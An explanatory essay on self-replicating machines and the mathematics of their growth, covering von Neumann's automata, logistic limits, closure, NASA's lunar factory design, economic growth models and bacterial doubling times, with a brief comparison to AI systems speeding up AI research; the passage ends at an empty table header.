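# Self-replicating machines, exponential growth and the resource limits that end it

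## Why things that copy themselves grow exponentially

A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself from materials and energy in its surroundings. Living cells do this, and after the Second World War the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do it too. Engineers have since designed self-copying factories for the Moon. Economists have studied economies that produce their own means of production, and AI researchers now ask what happens when AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. The same mathematics applies in each case, because what already exists produces more of itself, so the amount grows faster as it gets larger. This growth is exponential for as long as the inputs last.

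### Replicators

A replicator is a system that makes copies of itself from inputs in its surroundings. It may be a cell, a machine, or a set of factories that together can make every part of another set. The word comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used it more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his definition: "anything in the universe of which copies are made."

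The number of copies grows exponentially when each copy can make more copies. Suppose an office photocopier makes 20 copies of a page every minute. The page counts as a replicator in Dawkins's sense, but there are 1,200 copies after one hour and only 2,400 after two, because there is still just one photocopier making them. If it made photocopiers instead, each new one could start copying as well, and their number would grow exponentially. Genes are in much the same position as the page. A strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing; it needs the elaborate molecular machinery of a cell, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In a growing culture, the whole cell multiplies, including that machinery.

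No replicator can make copies from nothing. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, quote the mathematician John Kemeny, who wrote in 1955 that if reproduction meant creating an object out of nothing, no machine could reproduce, and neither could a human being. A living organism makes another like itself out of the inert matter around it. Every replicator therefore needs resources, any of which can become scarce.

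### From copying to the exponential equation

If a replicator needs a fixed time to build one copy, and each copy can start work as soon as it is finished, one machine becomes two, then 4, 8 and 16. After n cycles there are 2ⁿ machines, or a little over a million after 20 cycles.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, show what happens when parts of a copy start working before the whole copy is finished. A half-built factory may already contain a working lathe, which can help build the rest. Suppose the first half of a copy goes into service halfway through the cycle. By the end of the cycle, the original has finished the second half and the first half has built a quarter of another copy, so the total is 2.25 machines instead of 2. With three such steps per cycle the total is 2.37, and with four it is 2.44. As the steps become finer, the total approaches the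 number e, about 2.718. Money at 100% annual interest grows the same way. It doubles in a year if the bank adds the interest once, and grows 2.718-fold if the bank adds it continuously. After 20 cycles, continuous copying gives about 485 million machines, compared with about one million if each copy starts working only when it is complete.

The continuous case has a compact equation:

dN/dt = rN

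N is the number of replicators (or their total mass, or their output), t is time, and dN/dt is the speed at which N is rising. The growth rate r is the fraction by which N grows per unit of time: the new copies that each existing replicator adds, minus any that wear out. Dividing both sides by N leaves r alone on the right, and on the left the speed at which the logarithm of N is rising. So the logarithm climbs by the same amount in every unit of time, and N itself follows

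N(t) = N₀eʳᵗ

where N₀ is the number at the start. Everything rests on one assumption, that r stays the same however large N becomes. The millionth copy has to find its materials as easily as the first one did.

N doubles when eʳᵗ equals 2, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/r. A population of 1,000 that grows at 3% a year doubles in 0.693/0.03, or about 23 years. It reaches 2,000 after 23 years, 4,000 after 46 and 8,000 after 69, and it passes one million after about 231 years, when it has doubled ten times. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes double ten times in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Both populations grow exponentially, so exponential growth can be slow or fast.

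Human populations have sometimes grown exponentially for decades. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst checked this pattern against the United States census in a memoir of 1845, partly translated in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997). The population rose from 3.9 million in 1790 to 17.1 million in 1840. It grew by a factor of about 2.1 over any 25 years of that period, or roughly 3% a year. Verhulst thought the case exceptional because it needed a vast and fertile territory and a technically advanced people to settle it.

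### Other kinds of growth

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. The table compares exponential growth with three other kinds, each starting from 1.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Size at seven successive steps | How long each new doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the same amount at every step | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Twice as long as the one before |
| Polynomial (here, the square of the step number) | Rises as a fixed power of time | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 | 1.41 times as long as the one before |
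| Exponential | Multiplies by the same factor at every step | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | The same every time |
| Super-exponential | Multiplies by a factor that itself keeps rising | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040 | Less time than the one before |

The polynomial row is ahead of the exponential row until the seventh step. An exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial, but it can take a while, and the two are easy to confuse in a short stretch of data.

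Thomas Malthus based his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) on the gap between exponential and linear growth. His calculation, which Shulman reproduces, starts with 7 million people and enough food for them. Every 25 years the population doubles, while the food supply grows by enough to feed another 7 million. After a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million. After 225 years the ratio of people to food is 512 to 10.

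In singular growth, an extreme case of super-exponential growth, the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens, for example, when the relative growth rate is proportional to size, so that dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years. No physical process can follow such a curve to its end, but the equation can still describe the early part of a real one. It matters for AI because a system that improves its own ability to improve might grow this way for a time.

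### Verhulst's ceiling

Malthus's arithmetic shows that a population in a confined area cannot keep doubling. The statistician Udny Yule complained in 1925 that it shows nothing else, not even roughly what path the population takes instead. Verhulst, who worked on social statistics with Adolphe Quetelet in Brussels, had already proposed such a path. He published a first note on the subject in 1838.

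His fuller argument, in the 1845 memoir, begins at the moment when good land becomes hard to find. Until then the population grows by a constant percentage. Afterwards the percentage falls, and Verhulst had to choose a rule for the fall. He admitted that one could invent infinitely many, and took the simplest, in which the percentage drops in proportion to the number of people added. In modern symbols the result is the logistic equation:

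dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N, t and dN/dt mean the same as before. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the surroundings can support. The r in this equation is the growth rate the population would have if it were tiny compared with K. The bracket is the fraction of K still unused. When N is very small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When N is half of K, the bracket is one half and the population adds more members per year than at any other time. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

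The result is the S-shaped logistic curve. In an example from ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023), a population of one billion has an unconstrained growth rate (r) of 3% a year and a ceiling of 10 billion. After 23 years it reaches 1.8 billion, compared with 2 billion under exponential growth, a difference a census could easily miss. After 73 years it reaches 5 billion, compared with 9 billion. After two centuries it is just under 10 billion, compared with more than 400 billion.

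Yule pointed out that the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the beginning, long before the curve visibly bends. A population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising therefore cannot be on a single logistic curve, though it may be moving from one to another, as when a farming country starts to build industry.

The logistic curve has a poor forecasting record. Verhulst put the upper limit for Belgium at 9.4 million people. Pelseneer (2008), in *Verhulst, Pierre-François*, gives the population in 1967 as 9.58 million, and the magazine Nautilus has since put it at 11 million. The idea was largely forgotten for some 70 years after Verhulst's death, until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently arrived at the same equation in 1920. According to the history *Pierre-François Verhulst and the logistic law of population*, the approach is now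 obsolete for predicting human populations. It fails partly because the upper limit, K, depends not only on the land but also on what people know how to do with it and what they can bring in from elsewhere. The same caution applies to any limit proposed for a machine replicator.

### Stocks and flows

K also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of scarcity, a limited stock and a limited flow. A stock is an amount, such as savings, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as a salary. Someone with $60,000 in savings and no income can spend $20,000 a year for three years, or all of it in one year, and then has nothing left. Someone with no savings and a salary of $30,000 a year can keep spending for as long as the job lasts, but never more than $30,000 a year.

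Replicators face both stock limits and flow limits. A stock limit caps the total amount of a resource that a replicator can ever use, while a flow limit caps how much it can use per day or per year. The sugar in a sealed flask is a stock, and bacteria can use it as fast as they are able to until it is gone. Sunlight is a flow. A solar-powered factory cannot use up the Sun, but it also cannot increase the light that reaches a given patch of ground. Waste removal works like a flow too, since a machine that cannot shed its heat has to slow down, however much fuel it has. The logistic equation suits flow limits better, because a population can stay at its carrying capacity, K, indefinitely only if something keeps supplying it.

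### The comparison with AI

The table compares four systems on the same questions. In the third row, an automated economy is one in which machines do all the work, including making more machines. In the fourth, compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems.

| System | What multiplies | What goes into it | What could run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial culture | Cells | Sugar and other nutrients in the broth | Nutrients, oxygen, room for waste |
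| Self-copying factory | The full set of mining, processing and assembly machines | Local soil or ore, sunlight | Useful minerals within reach, power, rare elements |
| Automated economy | Robots, factories, power plants and chips together | Ores, energy, land | Energy, minerals, sites, ways to get rid of heat |
| AI systems doing AI research | Capacity to do research: more running copies, and better software for each | Compute, electricity, data, results of experiments | Compute, time for experiments, improvements that are still easy to find |

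The factory row is based on a NASA study's design for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", its first set of equipment. Freitas and Merkle report that the designers assumed a copying time of one year, with lunar soil as the raw material and solar cells for power. Ten years of doubling would multiply the seed about a thousandfold and raise its power supply from 1.7 megawatts to roughly 2 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. Freitas and Gilbreath expected any lunar factory to exhaust its local minerals eventually, so one attraction of a factory that copies itself was that the copies could go elsewhere.

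AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or the speed at which it does so. People compare it with replication because AI systems can do a growing share of AI research. If better systems do the research faster, they speed up the development of still better systems, much as new bacteria in a flask produce more bacteria. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from this loop. An industrial explosion is a slower, physical version in which automated factories build more automated factories.

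The comparison fits the physical version fairly closely, since a robot factory that builds robot factories is literally a replicator. It fits AI research less closely. Copying a finished program takes very little time or money, so the number of copies at work depends mostly on how much compute is available to run them. But AI research also improves the programs, which changes the growth rate r. A bacterium's daughters divide about as fast as their parent did, but an improved AI system might do research faster than the system that produced it. Growth could then become super-exponential. Easy discoveries might also run out, and growth would then slow even with plenty of chips and electricity.

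## How a machine can build a copy of itself

In manufacturing, machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as when an assembly line builds cars. Animals and plants, however, produce offspring as complicated as they are, and over many generations evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann asked whether a machine could do the same. He outlined his answer in a lecture in Pasadena, California, in September 1948, but had not finished the details when he died in 1957. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the manuscript and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. An automaton here is a machine that runs by itself according to fixed rules.

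A growing crystal repeats its own pattern, but this is a trivial kind of self-copying. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann ruled out such cases by requiring that a machine also be able to pass on changes to its descendants. The choice of parts can make the problem trivial too. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by plugging a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Von Neumann wanted parts simple enough that assembling them was real work, but not as small as single atoms, because the detail would then obscure the problem.

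### A description used twice

People have often argued that no machine can copy itself, because it would need a description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's design has four components, which Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, sets out in symbols. A constructor builds whatever an instruction tape describes. A copier duplicates any tape. A controller operates the other two in the right order. The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself. Replication takes three steps:

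1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller passes the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it without following it.
3. The controller attaches the duplicate tape to the new machine and releases the pair.

If D stands for the three devices together and I(D) for the tape that describes them, the result is

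D + I(D) → {D + I(D)} + {D + I(D)}

The regress never starts, because the tape has to describe only D. The new machine gets its tape from the copier, and a copier doesn't need a description of what it copies, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in a language that nobody in the office reads. The same trick works in English:

*Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

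Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. Sayama points out that programmers use the same method to write "quines", programs that print their own code.

The scheme's one condition is that the constructor must be able to build everything in D, including another constructor. Sayama stresses that this is far from trivial, and it accounts for most of the engineering difficulty.

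Von Neumann noticed that living things seem to work this way. In the 1948 lecture quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*, he compared the instructions to a gene and the copier's work to the fundamental act of reproduction. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA five years later. A cell does use its DNA in two ways, following the instructions to make proteins and duplicating the DNA for its offspring.

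A machine can also copy itself without a stored description. Freitas and Gilbreath review later designs by Richard Laing in which one machine inspects another. In one design, an active machine examines a switched-off twin part by part, twice, and uses what it finds to build one active machine and one switched-off machine.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann thought that a machine had to be above a threshold of complexity to make others as complex as itself or more so. A machine below the threshold can make only simpler things, and anything those make is simpler still, so the line soon dies out. The threshold depends on what counts as a part.

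A constructor that follows a tape can build a machine more complicated than itself, if the tape is long enough to describe one. Suppose the tape describes D plus an extra tool, such as a drill. Each copy then has a drill and a tape that describes one. If a copying error changes the description of the drill, the next machine has a different drill and passes the change on. Most such changes will be useless or harmful, but a few may be improvements, and natural selection can act on them. An error in the description of D itself is more likely to leave the machine unable to reproduce.

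This result shows only what is possible in principle. A real machine above the threshold would not necessarily improve over time, and an industrial designer would probably want exact copies.

### Two models

Von Neumann described his machine in two ways. In the kinematic model, which he worked out only informally, a machine with a movable arm floats among spare parts. It picks up a part and checks whether it is the one specified on its tape. If not, it throws the part back and tries another. If so, it attaches the part and looks for the next. After finishing the body of the new machine, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

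The cellular model has no moving parts. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested it because the sea of parts was hard to treat rigorously. It consists of an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At every tick, each square changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of active squares. It extends an arm into an empty region and sets the squares there one by one until they form a copy. Von Neumann showed mathematically that such a pattern could build any pattern of passive squares, including a passive version of itself that it could then switch on.

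Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working version in 1995, with 32 states instead of 29. The machine's body has 6,329 squares, and the tape that describes it has 145,315, about 23 times as many. One replication takes 63 billion ticks.

The cellular model shows that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself, but it leaves out materials, since an empty square can become any part without using up any material. The kinematic model is closer to engineering, but it assumes a supply of finished parts. A real replicator has to make its parts and the tools that make them.

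### Closure

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicating system can supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide it into three kinds. Matter closure means the system can obtain every material, make every part and assemble the parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right form, for this work. Information closure means it can direct all the work without outside help. A fully closed system still takes in ore and sunlight, but nobody has to prepare them.

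Closure also requires the factory to make enough of each part quickly enough. If one copy needs 10,000 ball bearings and the factory makes 1,000 a year, copying will take ten years unless the factory first builds more machines for making bearings.

Each new machine has parts of its own, which may require more new machines. Freitas and Zachary give a simple test of whether this ever ends. Suppose a design starts with 100 kinds of parts, and making each kind requires, on average, 0.5 kinds not yet on the list. The list grows by 50, then 25, then 12.5, and levels off at 200. If the average is 0.9, it levels off at 1,000. If the average is one or more, the list never stops growing, and closure is impossible.

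The world's factories, mines and power stations, with the people who run them, already make everything needed to build more factories, mines and power stations. Freitas and Zachary take this as evidence that complete closure is possible, which seems right, but they call the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" unknown.

### The missing 10%

Suppose that a 100-ton factory can make 90% of its own parts by mass and that a copy doesn't work without the other 10%. With enough imports, the factory doubles every year. The table compares its growth when imports rise as fast as it needs with its growth when they stay at 10 tons a year.

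| Year | Mass at the end of the year if imports keep up (tons) | Imports needed during the year (tons) | Mass at the end of the year if imports stay at 10 tons a year (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 160 | 600 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 5,120 | 1,100 |
| 15 | 3,276,800 | 163,840 | 1,600 |

With fixed imports, growth becomes linear from the second year on. The factory could make far more of the easy parts, but they would pile up unused. If M is the factory's mass, c its closure and I the imports per year, then once imports are the bottleneck

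dM/dt = I/(1 − c)

Each imported ton allows 10 tons of new factory at 90% closure and 100 tons at 99%. In both cases, growth is still linear if imports arrive at a constant rate. If the suppliers expand by 3% a year, the factory's growth will eventually settle at 3% a year too. This limit disappears only at full closure.

Percentages by mass can also mislead. A factory missing only its computer chips might be 99.9% complete by mass, but it wouldn't run.

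### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed early attempt at closure was NASA's 100-ton lunar seed, which a team designed during a ten-week summer study at Santa Clara University in 1980. After landing, the seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across and then grow outward from the edge. The table gives the masses Freitas and Gilbreath list for the seed's main systems.

| System | What it does | Mass (tons) |
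|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Tell the mobile robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, and bring back the waste as landfill | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separates the soil into useful elements and makes chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts from metal and basalt | 0.1–20.4 |
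| Assembly | Stores parts, joins them into machines, and installs and repairs the machines | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Directs everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |

The total is between 63 and 146 tons, so the team called 100 tons plausible. The robots that assemble parts weigh about a ton at most. The chemical plant could weigh more than everything else combined, and it uses most of the power.

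The team chose a seed mass of 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much to the Moon. Making the seed much smaller would also have been difficult, because the smallest practical version of one of the acid-processing plants weighed about a ton and the design needed two of them. The one-year copying time was also a trial value, and it referred to a "working year". The study's growth table counts that as two calendar years, probably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. By that count, the factory would double every two calendar years.

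The study calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for its materials. Aluminium makes up about 7% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so 15 kilograms of soil contain one kilogram of aluminium. A kilogram of copper takes about 70 tons, so the design uses aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt. A factory made from 18 carefully chosen elements could get them all from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of new factory. A factory that used the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply over 90% of each kilogram of factory.

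The last few per cent of a copy therefore cost far more than the rest. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% of a copy on the Moon and send the remainder from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts". The likely ones were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. A 100-ton copy would need 5 to 10 tons of them, but the tenth doubling alone would need about 2,600 to 5,100 tons, or roughly 100 to 200 Apollo-sized loads.

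The calculation covers only chemical elements and assumes that the factory can extract 93% of every element it needs. The study offered only a design procedure for the harder question of whether the machines could turn those elements into every part they contain. The often-quoted figure of 90 to 96% closure comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves.

For information closure, the team estimated that the seed's computers would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which is less than an ordinary phone holds today. Software that can run and repair a whole factory unattended is much harder to obtain than the memory to store it. The study's fallback was to have people on Earth operate the machines remotely, at least at first.

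*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimates how much equipment and time lunar industry would need to reach the "ignition point" at which it sustains its own expansion. In this more gradual approach, early generations of equipment would rely heavily on parts from Earth, and later ones less and less. Based on the modelling behind this approach, industry in space could become self-sufficient in 20 to 40 years. On this account, most of the remaining technical work is in robotics and 3D printing.

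### What people have built and designed

In *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a 20-year programme to develop a replicator on Earth. Freitas and Gilbreath describe four stages. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must do the same to prove that it is "fertile". In the second, the robot also makes other products. In the third, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts itself. In the fourth, it starts from ore and soil.

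The best-known machine that makes some of its own parts is the RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer launched as an open project at the University of Bath in 2005. A RepRap prints many of the plastic pieces for another RepRap, but it has only partial matter closure because its owner buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic. It also takes its electricity from the wall. The owner assembles the new printer by hand, which in von Neumann's scheme is the constructor's main job. RepRaps spread quickly because people wanted printers and were willing to do this work.

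Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, describes a design that does all the assembly but makes none of the parts. It uses five basic kinds of block. Simple blocks are building material, and dissolvable blocks are temporary supports. Mover blocks expand to push other blocks along, gluer blocks join their neighbours together, and sorter blocks distinguish other blocks using ridges that fit the grooves in them.

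The instructions are a tape of blocks with raised and lowered sections. Small carriers each hold one block and have a shape that fits one section of the tape. They are modelled on the molecules that bring amino acids to a cell's ribosomes. A decoder tries carriers against the tape until one fits, then pushes off its block and moves the tape along. A builder glues the blocks into rows, the rows into sheets and the sheets into a solid machine. Another machine copies the tape. Lano estimates that a system with eight types of block needs at least 19 machines, including several versions of the movers and sorters. These machines would contain about 2,280 blocks in total, and the tape 72,960. As in the cellular automaton of 1995, the description is much bigger than the machine.

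Lano tested the machines in computer simulations but has not built them. The simulated world has no gravity or fluid friction, and blocks never rotate, so the builder cannot easily build another builder in the right orientation. In a real fluid, only about 4% of randomly turned blocks would face the right way for the sorter to recognise them on one pass, and a single jam could stop the whole system. Lano concludes that self-replication is within the reach of current technology. The design reasonably supports this conclusion for assembly, but it assumes an unlimited supply of movers, each of which is a small motor with its own timing. Making those motors from raw materials would be a much larger job than gluing them together.

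### Why an industrial replicator is a network

A single lathe can make only a few of its own parts. A workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts of every tool in it, if someone supplies the metal and does the planning and assembly. A system can make a larger share of its own parts as it includes more kinds of machine, because each can make parts the others can't. The workshop still needs steel, which requires a mine, a furnace and a power station. The workshop also needs motors and chips, which require wire mills, chemical plants and cleanrooms.

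A robot that carried all the equipment needed to copy itself would be impractically large, and most of the equipment would stand idle most of the time. A chip plant can supply thousands of robots, and a chemical works below a certain size barely functions. It makes more sense for one plant of each kind to serve many others. The replicator is then the whole set of plants, and no single plant can copy itself.

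Such a network can grow without building a complete copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary distinguish replication, in which a system makes a separate copy, from growth, in which it adds to itself. A network can add a furnace one month and a power station the next, and it still grows exponentially if all its essential parts expand at the same steady percentage rate. If chip production grows at 5% a year and robot assembly could grow at 50%, the number of working robots will soon grow at about 5%, unless the network shifts resources into making chips or uses fewer chips in each robot. Von Neumann also studied this kind of problem, in a model of an expanding economy whose industries supply one another.

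## What sets the doubling time

Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, while NASA's lunar factory was designed to take a year. Most of the difference comes from how much a replicator has to produce to make a copy, compared with how fast it produces, and from how long each new part waits before it starts work.

### Payback time

The payback time of equipment, written P, is the time it needs to produce as much as its makers spent on it. Suppose a workshop has 100 machine tools and uses them to make 50 more a year. It needs two years to make as many tools as it already has, so P is two years. The number of tools grows by 50/100, or 0.5, a year, which is 1/P. A bigger workshop makes more tools but also has more, so the rate stays the same:

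λ = 1/P

where λ is the growth rate. The doubling time is 0.693P, or about 17 months. It is shorter than the payback time because the new tools help to make others.

This rate is a maximum. If the workshop sells half of its new tools, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If it keeps all of them and 10% of its tools wear out each year, λ is 0.4.

Durability matters less when growth is fast. If nothing wears out, the average age of equipment in an economy growing steadily at rate λ is 1/λ. That is 33 years at 3% a year but only one year at a growth rate of 1 a year, so at the faster rate there is little point in building machines that last 25 years.

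The workshop may quickly make as many tools as were used to build it and still run short of steel or electricity. Finding the growth rate of a whole economy therefore requires a model in which many goods are used to make one another.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann presented such a model to a mathematics seminar at Princeton in the winter of 1932. He published it in German in 1938, and an English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, appeared in 1945.

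The model starts with a list of production processes. Each process takes in fixed amounts of some goods and, one time step later, produces fixed amounts of others. Worn machines count as separate goods from new ones, so a process might turn steel and a new lathe into machine parts and a one-year-old lathe. Workers' food counts as an input, like fuel.

Von Neumann made three large assumptions: doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs, labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and the economy reinvests everything except the necessities of life. The model therefore gives the speed of growth before any resource runs short, and includes nothing that could end that growth.

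He then looked for a way to run the economy so that every part of it expands by the same factor, α, in each time step. This requires that, for every good,

α × (amount used in one step) ≤ (amount produced in that step)

Suppose an economy uses 100 tons of steel and 100 tons of copper a year, and produces 150 tons of steel and 120 tons of copper. Copper limits its expansion to a factor of 1.2, leaving some steel surplus. If it moves equipment from steel to copper, it might produce 135 tons of each and expand by a factor of 1.35. The economy has reached its largest α when no such change would raise the lowest ratio of output to input. Von Neumann proved that a largest α always exists, though several mixes of processes may achieve it.

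The same mathematics determines prices. A good in surplus has a price of zero, and the economy doesn't use any process that would lose money. Von Neumann also showed that the rate of interest equals the rate of growth. If an economy can grow by 35% a year, nobody will lend for less than 35%, because reinvesting would earn more.

An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. An economy that starts with the wrong mix of equipment has to change the mix before it can grow this fast. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes a group of results called turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run path for an economy stays close to its fastest-growing mix for most of the way. They are named after American toll motorways, because on a long journey it is worth driving to the motorway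 first, even if it isn't on the direct route.

De Martino and colleagues also review studies of economies with randomly chosen processes, in which outputs and inputs are equal on average. Such an economy can usually grow only if it has more processes than goods, because it can then do without the bad ones. Adding more processes speeds up growth a lot at first and much less later. The fastest-growing economies use only a small fraction of their available processes and waste almost nothing.

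### An example with two goods

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power units, which are small power plants of a standard size. The table shows the equipment it needs, ignoring wear.

| To make one of these a year | Machines needed | Power units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Power unit | 1 | 0.5 |

An economy with 200 machines and 100 power units can use half of each to make 200 machines a year and the other half to make 100 power units a year. Both stocks then grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, so the economy doubles in a little over eight months.

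Every process in the table uses two machines for each power unit, so any other mix leaves some machines or power units idle. With 250 machines and 50 power units, 150 machines would have no power.

The general method is to write the needs as equations. If the economy makes m machines and p power units a year, it needs

machines: 0.5m + 1p

power units: 0.25m + 0.5p

In steady growth, the output of each good is λ times the existing stock of it, so each stock is 1/λ times the output. Steady growth therefore requires a mix of m and p that both equations multiply by the same number, 1/λ. The mix is called an eigenvector and the number an eigenvalue. With m = 2 and p = 1, the equations give 2 and 1, so the eigenvalue is 1 and λ is 1 a year. When a table has more than one eigenvalue, the largest sets the growth rate, since the others require negative amounts of some good. The largest eigenvalue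 is in effect the payback time of the whole economy, in years.

Now suppose engineers halve the number of machines needed to make power units, so that making one power unit a year takes only 0.5 machines. The best mix shifts to about 1.41 machines per power unit. The eigenvalue falls to 0.854, and λ rises to 1/0.854, or about 1.17 a year. Growth is only 17% faster because the other three requirements are unchanged.

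Each good also limits growth separately. To make 100 power units a year, the power industry needs 50 power units for itself. The economy therefore has at least 50, so the growth rate of its stock of power units cannot exceed 100/50, or 2 per year, even with unlimited machines. The self-payback time of power units, which is how long they take to replace themselves when nothing else is scarce, is half a year. If power units needed four times as much power to make, their self-payback time would be two years, and the growth rate of the whole economy could not exceed 0.5 per year, however much machine-making improved.

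The good with the slowest self-payback therefore limits the growth rate of the whole economy. Actual growth is usually below this limit because goods also depend on each other. In the example, both self-paybacks allow a rate of 2 a year, but the economy grows at only 1. Removing the tightest limit may not help much, since another is often nearly as tight. In a calculation from US industry data, making all energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit it.

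### Delays

Builders commit materials and energy well before a factory produces anything, a delay which we have ignored so far. The lag, L, is the average time between this commitment and the first output. If a factory takes a year to build and the work proceeds steadily, L is about six months.

With a lag, the equipment that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. In an economy growing at rate λ, it was smaller by a factor of exp(λL), where exp(x) means eˣ. The growth rate is therefore 1/P divided by this factor, which rearranges to

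λP·exp(λL) = 1

No simple formula gives λ, but a computer solves the equation instantly. The table shows the results for two payback times.

| Lag | Growth rate per year if P is 1 year | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate per year if P is 0.1 years | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 0.82 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 11.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
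| 1 year | 0.57 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 19.5 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

A one-year construction lag cuts the growth rate from 1 to 0.57 a year when the payback time is a year, and from 10 to 1.7 a year when it is a tenth of a year. Steel that sits in an unfinished factory for a year could have gone into equipment that was already multiplying. At a growth rate of 1 a year, that equipment would have grown 2.7-fold by the end of the year. In an economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year, the same lag would lower growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so builders today have much less reason to hurry.

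*Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) uses the same equation for bacteria. A population can double in less time than its lag, because the next copies can start before the last ones are finished. But doubling n times per lag, instead of once, requires a payback time shorter by a factor of n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. With a one-year lag, an economy needs a payback time of about nine months to double once a year, 66 days to double twice a year, and about 8 days to double four times a year.

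Adding machines doesn't by itself shorten the doubling time because, as Jun and colleagues point out, doubling the number of machines also doubles the number that need copying. The same holds for adding arms to a single replicator. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, the generation time, or the time a replicator takes to build one copy, depends on the number of assembly steps and how many its arms can do per second. A second arm doubles the speed, but if it also doubles the number of steps, the generation time stays the same. Faster or more specialised arms shorten it as long as they don't add too many steps.

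### The cell as a factory

Jun and colleagues describe a cell as a factory whose product is another factory. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that join amino acids into chains, make its proteins. They are the nearest thing in a cell to von Neumann's constructor, but the complete constructor includes other machines too, because ribosomes cannot make the RNA that forms their own working core. RNA polymerase makes that RNA from instructions in the DNA.

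A cell, much like a workshop, needs time to make enough material for a copy of itself. *A Minimalistic Resource Allocation Model to Explain Ubiquitous Increase in Protein Expression* estimates this time by dividing all the protein in the cell by the amount its ribosomes make per second. If a larger share of the protein is in ribosomes, the cell can copy itself sooner.

The extreme case is a cell that consists of nothing but ribosomes. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the proteins of one ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome adds 21 a second. It therefore needs about six minutes to make a set of its own proteins, according to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*. Biologists usually treat this as the shortest possible doubling time, but if each new ribosome started work as soon as it was finished, the number would double in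 about four minutes.

A real cell needs much more than ribosomes. In *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023) calculated how the minimum doubling time rises as a model cell has to copy more kinds of parts.

| What the model cell has to copy | Shortest doubling time (minutes) |
|---|---|
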